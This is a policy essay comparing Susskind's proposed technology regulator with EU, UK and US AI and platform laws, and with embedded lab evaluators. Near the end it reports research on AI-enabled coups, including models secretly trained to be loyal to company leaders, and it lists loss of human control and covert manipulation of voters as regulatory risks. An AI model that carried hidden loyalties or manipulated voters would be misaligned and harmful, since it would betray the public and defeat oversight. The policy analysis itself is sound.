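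Elected politicians could set the aims and leave the Authority to apply them. The British government, for example, sets the Bank of England a 2 per cent inflation target, and the Bank chooses the interest rate to meet it. This division would suit Susskind's wider views. He told Fitch that we tend to treat politicians as technocratic managers, but may want them to help answer deeper questions about how to live well. However, "protect democracy" is much vaguer than a 2 per cent target, so a legislature would have to give the Authority narrower instructions, perhaps including rules on changes to rankings before elections.

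Citizens could help write those instructions. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 randomly selected people and a chairperson considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion and recommended replacing it. In 2018, about 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the ban. Ordinary people can evidently deal with a bitterly contested moral question, but one success does not show that they could deal with a long series of technical ones.

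Nobody elected the technology executives who now decide how to rank political news. Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* podcast quoted Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, as saying that technology companies already govern and that we should ask with what oversight and legitimacy. This answers critics of the Authority who would leave matters as they are, but not those who would rather have legislatures and courts decide.

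### Could a government capture the Authority?

In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent regulators, including the Federal Trade Commission, to submit significant new rules to the White House for review. The order also bound their staff to the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general. The following month he dismissed the commission's two Democratic members. An American Authority could expect similar pressure, and control of it would be more valuable, because it would supervise the places where voters read about the government. In the hypothetical case, the governing party gained from the new ranking, so an Authority under that party's control could ignore the complaint.

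Competition law is open to the same misuse. One example, discussed with Francis Fukuyama on another Chicago Booth Review podcast, is the first Trump administration's attempt to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner, allegedly because the president disliked the coverage on CNN, a Time Warner channel. The Justice Department denied any political motive. A federal judge rejected its case in 2018, and the purchase went ahead.

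Courts can therefore protect companies from a captured regulator, at least when there is time for a trial. Fixed terms and members from several parties would also help, though the events of 2025 suggest that a determined president can weaken such protections. Limiting what the Authority can order may be a more reliable safeguard. Fukuyama has proposed letting users choose outside companies to filter and rank their feeds, which would reduce a platform's influence without giving it to the state. A captured Authority could do little damage if it could only impose that choice or make companies publish their ranking changes. The power to dictate a ranking six weeks before an election would be much more dangerous, but the Authority would have needed it to restore the opposition's audience in time for the vote.

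## How far current platform and AI rules police political power

### What Susskind has said since 2023

Susskind's recent work pays more attention to which kinds of technology societies develop than to how a regulator might supervise that technology. His book *Growth: A Reckoning* (2024) is about how growth goes along with almost every measure of human flourishing, yet also seems responsible for many of our greatest problems. Explaining part of its argument on a 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Preparing for an AI Economy (with Daniel Susskind)*, he said that politicians are more like sailors in a small boat, who can choose their direction as well as their speed, although they tend to picture themselves as train drivers, who control only the speed.

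His main example is tax. Since 1981, he said, the effective US tax rate on employing a person has been higher than the rate on using a machine, which rewards companies for developing technology that replaces workers. A government could change that, but Susskind doubts that steering technology is the panacea some people hope for, because its effects are hard to predict. Cash machines looked like a disaster for American bank tellers, yet the number of tellers rose, partly because they started giving financial advice. The Authority would face a similar difficulty if it tried to judge a product's political effects before anyone had used it.

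Susskind is wary of AI companies' claims because, he told the podcast, they have extraordinary financial incentives to talk up their systems. He still takes seriously their aim of building machines that outperform people at almost every cognitive task, because so much money and talent has gone into it. In *What Will Remain for People to Do* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, he asks which jobs people might keep even if the companies succeed. Some would survive for moral reasons. For example, many people think a human should decide whether to send someone to prison. Susskind thinks this view will last only among those who would insist on a human judge no matter how much better the machine's decisions became.

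Susskind counts AI alignment, the work of making an AI system act in line with human values, among the tasks that people generally think humans should do. The essay does not mention the Authority or specify which humans should do this work. If a company's own staff do it, humans are in charge but the public still has no say.

Two of his Gresham College lectures come closer to his earlier concern with power. In *The Future of Creativity* (2026), he calls intellectual property law the most important toolbox societies have for shaping how ideas are created and shared. He says that who owns and controls ideas is a profound question about "how we live together in society", which is almost exactly how he defined political power in 2020. *The Romantic History of Copyright* (2026) covers the fight between large technology companies that want data to train AI and creators who do not want to give it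 away. In May 2027, in *Rethinking Copyright in the Age of AI*, he is due to argue that governments should replace the copyright system rather than patch it.

### Comparing the Authority with existing law

None of this work compares the Authority with the laws governments have passed since Susskind proposed it, so the comparison below is not his. It covers the harms each set of rules addresses, whether officials can inspect the technology, who judges, and what they can order.

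| Rules | Harms covered | Inspection | Who judges | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susskind's Authority (proposed) | Threats to liberty, democracy and social justice | Yes | A specialist regulator | Not specified |
| EU Digital Services Act | Illegal content; risks to elections, fundamental rights and health | Yes | The company, its auditors, then mainly the European Commission | Changes in conduct; fines up to 6% of turnover |
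| EU AI Act | Banned and high-risk uses; serious risks from the most capable models | Yes | National authorities and the Commission | Correction or withdrawal; fines up to 7% of turnover |
| UK digital markets regime | Effects of entrenched market power | Yes | The competition authority | Changes in conduct; fines up to 10% of turnover |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws | Mainly catastrophic risks | Limited; Illinois requires private audits from 2028 | The company first, then state officials | Mainly fines |
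| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals in Congress | Dangers from the most advanced models | By private verifiers or, under SAFE AI, by government | The US Commerce Department | Blocking a model |

### The Digital Services Act

Of the current rules, the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to what the Authority would do on democracy. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each company must assess, at least once a year, how its service could harm elections, public debate or fundamental rights. It must also do so before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks.

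Under this approach, regulators don't have to define excessive power. A company can break the law by failing to look for a risk, or by doing too little about one it has found, even if nobody can show that any votes changed. If the hypothetical social network that changed its ranking six weeks before an election had enough EU users to qualify, the Commission could ask for its risk assessment and demand an explanation of the new ranking. If the danger were serious and urgent, the Commission could also order temporary measures.

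The Commission took similar steps in January 2025, about five weeks before Germany's federal election. It asked X for internal documents about its recommendation system and any recent changes to it, and ordered the company to keep records of future changes. The Commission had, at least on paper, the access that Susskind wants for the Authority.

The European Commission has been much slower to decide cases under the Digital Services Act than to open them. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu. Within two weeks the Commission opened a case into whether TikTok had done enough about the risk of manipulation. Romania reran the election in May 2025, before the Commission reached a decision. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million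 against X in December 2025, was for breaches that are much easier to prove than damage to an election: misleading account verification, an inadequate record of advertisements and restrictions on researchers' access to data.

The fine also showed how much foreign political pressure such a regulator can face. Later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Act, from entering the country. A small country's regulator, acting alone, would probably find this pressure harder to resist.

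### The EU AI Act

The Digital Services Act doesn't cover parole software or driverless cars. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers more of what Susskind calls social justice. Its rules depend largely on what a system is for, so they can apply to a small specialist company like Northpointe as well as to Google. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, help the authorities predict whether someone will reoffend, or are meant to influence how people vote.

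Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Officials will be able to demand the source code if documents and tests do not show whether a product complies. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027. Even then, the Act will not settle the argument over COMPAS, because it requires suppliers to look for bias but does not specify which of the rival measures of fairness to use.

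The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. An official code of practice helps developers show that they comply, but it is voluntary and Meta refused to sign it. The code lists four risks that signatories must always consider: help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control; and "harmful manipulation". The last includes using persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs of large populations, so it could well cover a chatbot that secretly steered voters.

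### The United Kingdom's digital markets regime

Britain gave its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) new powers over the largest technology companies in January 2025. The CMA can impose special rules on a company that has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity. It has decided that Google has such power in search, and that Apple and Google have it in mobile platforms. Tania van den Brande, who directs digital markets work at the CMA, said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that the CMA has no reason to step in if competition is working well.

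Susskind complained about this limit, but the regime can still protect public life indirectly. Van den Brande said that newspapers depend on Google for readers and so have little bargaining power when Google uses their articles, including in AI products. If they earn less, they may invest less in good journalism. In January 2026 the CMA proposed giving publishers more control over this use and requiring Google to rank search results fairly. The ranking rule could help a news site that Google had unfairly pushed down, but it is meant to protect businesses and consumers rather than political debate.

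The CMA can require a designated company to change its usual conduct, or to run a test, to produce evidence. This power would be particularly useful to the Authority because it could cover the kind of experiment needed to find out whether a new ranking affects turnout. Parliament has therefore already accepted that a regulator may sometimes need to make a technology company experiment, though it did so for the sake of competition.

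### American laws on frontier AI

In the United States, the states have acted first, and much of their effort has gone into regulating frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires similar publications but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect in 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

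These laws deal with disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that New York's law also requires a single incident. A chatbot that secretly mobilised one party's supporters would not qualify, and neither would a recruitment model that rejected women in thousands of separate decisions. Other laws may forbid the discrimination, but a developer could comply with California's frontier law without checking for either problem.

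California also lets each developer write its own safety framework and then penalizes the developer for breaking it, so the company makes the first judgement about what is safe enough. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the emphasis on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier California bill, vetoed by the governor, that put more weight on liability. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

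American legislators have a good reason to begin with catastrophes. Almost everyone agrees that mass deaths are bad, while a rule about political influence raises First Amendment problems. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social network's choices about which posts to show are generally protected expression, and that a state may not override them merely to achieve a better ideological balance. An American version of the Authority would therefore have great difficulty ordering a company to restore the opposition's audience. It would have a stronger legal case for requiring some kinds of disclosure, though companies could challenge those requirements in court too.

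### The proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. This is a change from the original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, which would have overridden new state laws on audits and incident reports, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

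The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Both would rely on private organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Of the three, it is closest to Susskind's plan to have officials examine the technology.

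It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Such a limit would restrain a company's power in a broad sense, since a company far ahead of its rivals and the state could be very hard to control. But officials would be assessing whether a model was dangerous, and a safe model could still treat voters and parties unfairly. Most of the measures would start after 18 months, though the commerce secretary would gain emergency powers to halt a model almost at once.

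The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five leading laboratories, so having government carry out the tests could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. The government would need enough staff and equipment to keep up with every release. Otherwise, inspectors would have to delay models or approve them without proper testing.

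### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outsiders already work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom American regulators station in large banks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. The following month OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

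These evaluators can see internal data and models still in development, which an outsider testing a finished product cannot. They can also contradict the company in public. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers speed up, so readers could not check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

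METR has less power than the bank examiners it is compared with. Bank examiners are public officials with a legal right to see a bank's books, and regulators can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to give it, and it can only publish its findings and hope that somebody acts on them. METR is more open, though, because bank examiners' reports are usually secret.

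Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them frankly, but an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill cannot protect those employees. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers over what it called a breach of trust in handling sensitive information. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, quote one of them as believing they were fired for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. Another, Tomek Korbak, told the Associated Press that managers had objected to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI denies that it fired the researchers for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

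These arrangements deal mainly with dangerous abilities, safety and the pace of progress. The same access could show whether a chatbot favours one party, but the company would have to agree to that check, whereas a public inspector could insist on it. Government may soon make outside scrutiny less voluntary. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. But the companies would choose and pay these auditors, who would not answer to the public as a public inspector would.

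### Does advanced AI make private power more dangerous?

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues that people worry too much about whether humans can control AI and too little about "who controls those who control the AI". Factories in the Industrial Revolution automated particular physical tasks, but a few AI companies could supply much of the thinking on which the whole world economy depends. They could then cut off a company they disliked, or threaten an entire country with what would amount to a national strike.

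He describes this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. It depends partly on how hard the leading companies are to catch. If they need vast amounts of capital and know things their rivals do not, a few will dominate. But a country that can download a good substitute is harder to threaten, and there is some evidence that good substitutes are possible. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a downloadable model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model as persuasive as a much larger one.

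It still has to run the substitute somewhere. Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, argues in *Who rules the AI age* (2025) that governments everywhere are growing dependent on large technology companies' cloud services and AI, with only the United States and China on a more equal footing. She has since called Amazon, Microsoft and Google "capitalism's de facto unelected rulers" (Rikap, 2026). That exaggerates their power, because these companies still obey courts and pay taxes, and governments can also use them. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the US government imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. The episode alarmed other European institutions that use American software, and the power they feared was at least as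 much Washington's as Microsoft's.

Carvalho regards competition policy as a critical remedy. He argues that a company cannot coerce a country by threatening to withdraw a service if several others can provide it. Regulators could stop AI companies from buying their rivals or from using control of cloud computing to favour their own models. Customers would help keep companies in check by leaving, and no official would have to decide which political influence was acceptable.

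The case for state oversight is stronger where customers cannot see the danger. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, because machines could do work for which earlier plotters needed soldiers and officials. One of their fears is that a company's leaders could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, then sell it to the government or the army. Having five suppliers instead of one would not reveal the hidden loyalty, and might make it harder to check them all. An inspector with access to the training records would have a much better chance of finding it. Competition can also encourage companies to spend less time on safety when a rival is about to release a better model.

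Both remedies need a government willing to act against the companies. In Carvalho's scenario, governments exempt their AI companies from ordinary rules because they want growth and fear falling behind other countries, and eventually bring the companies into the security services. A government would then have little wish to break up its partners and would be a poor judge of them.

The companies are also helping to write the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. A spokesperson quoted in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) said the draft would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, accept independent evaluation and maintain strong security. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*,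 called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Companies have every right to propose laws, but because Anthropic knows more about its models than most legislators do, legislators need their own experts to tell them what such a draft leaves out.
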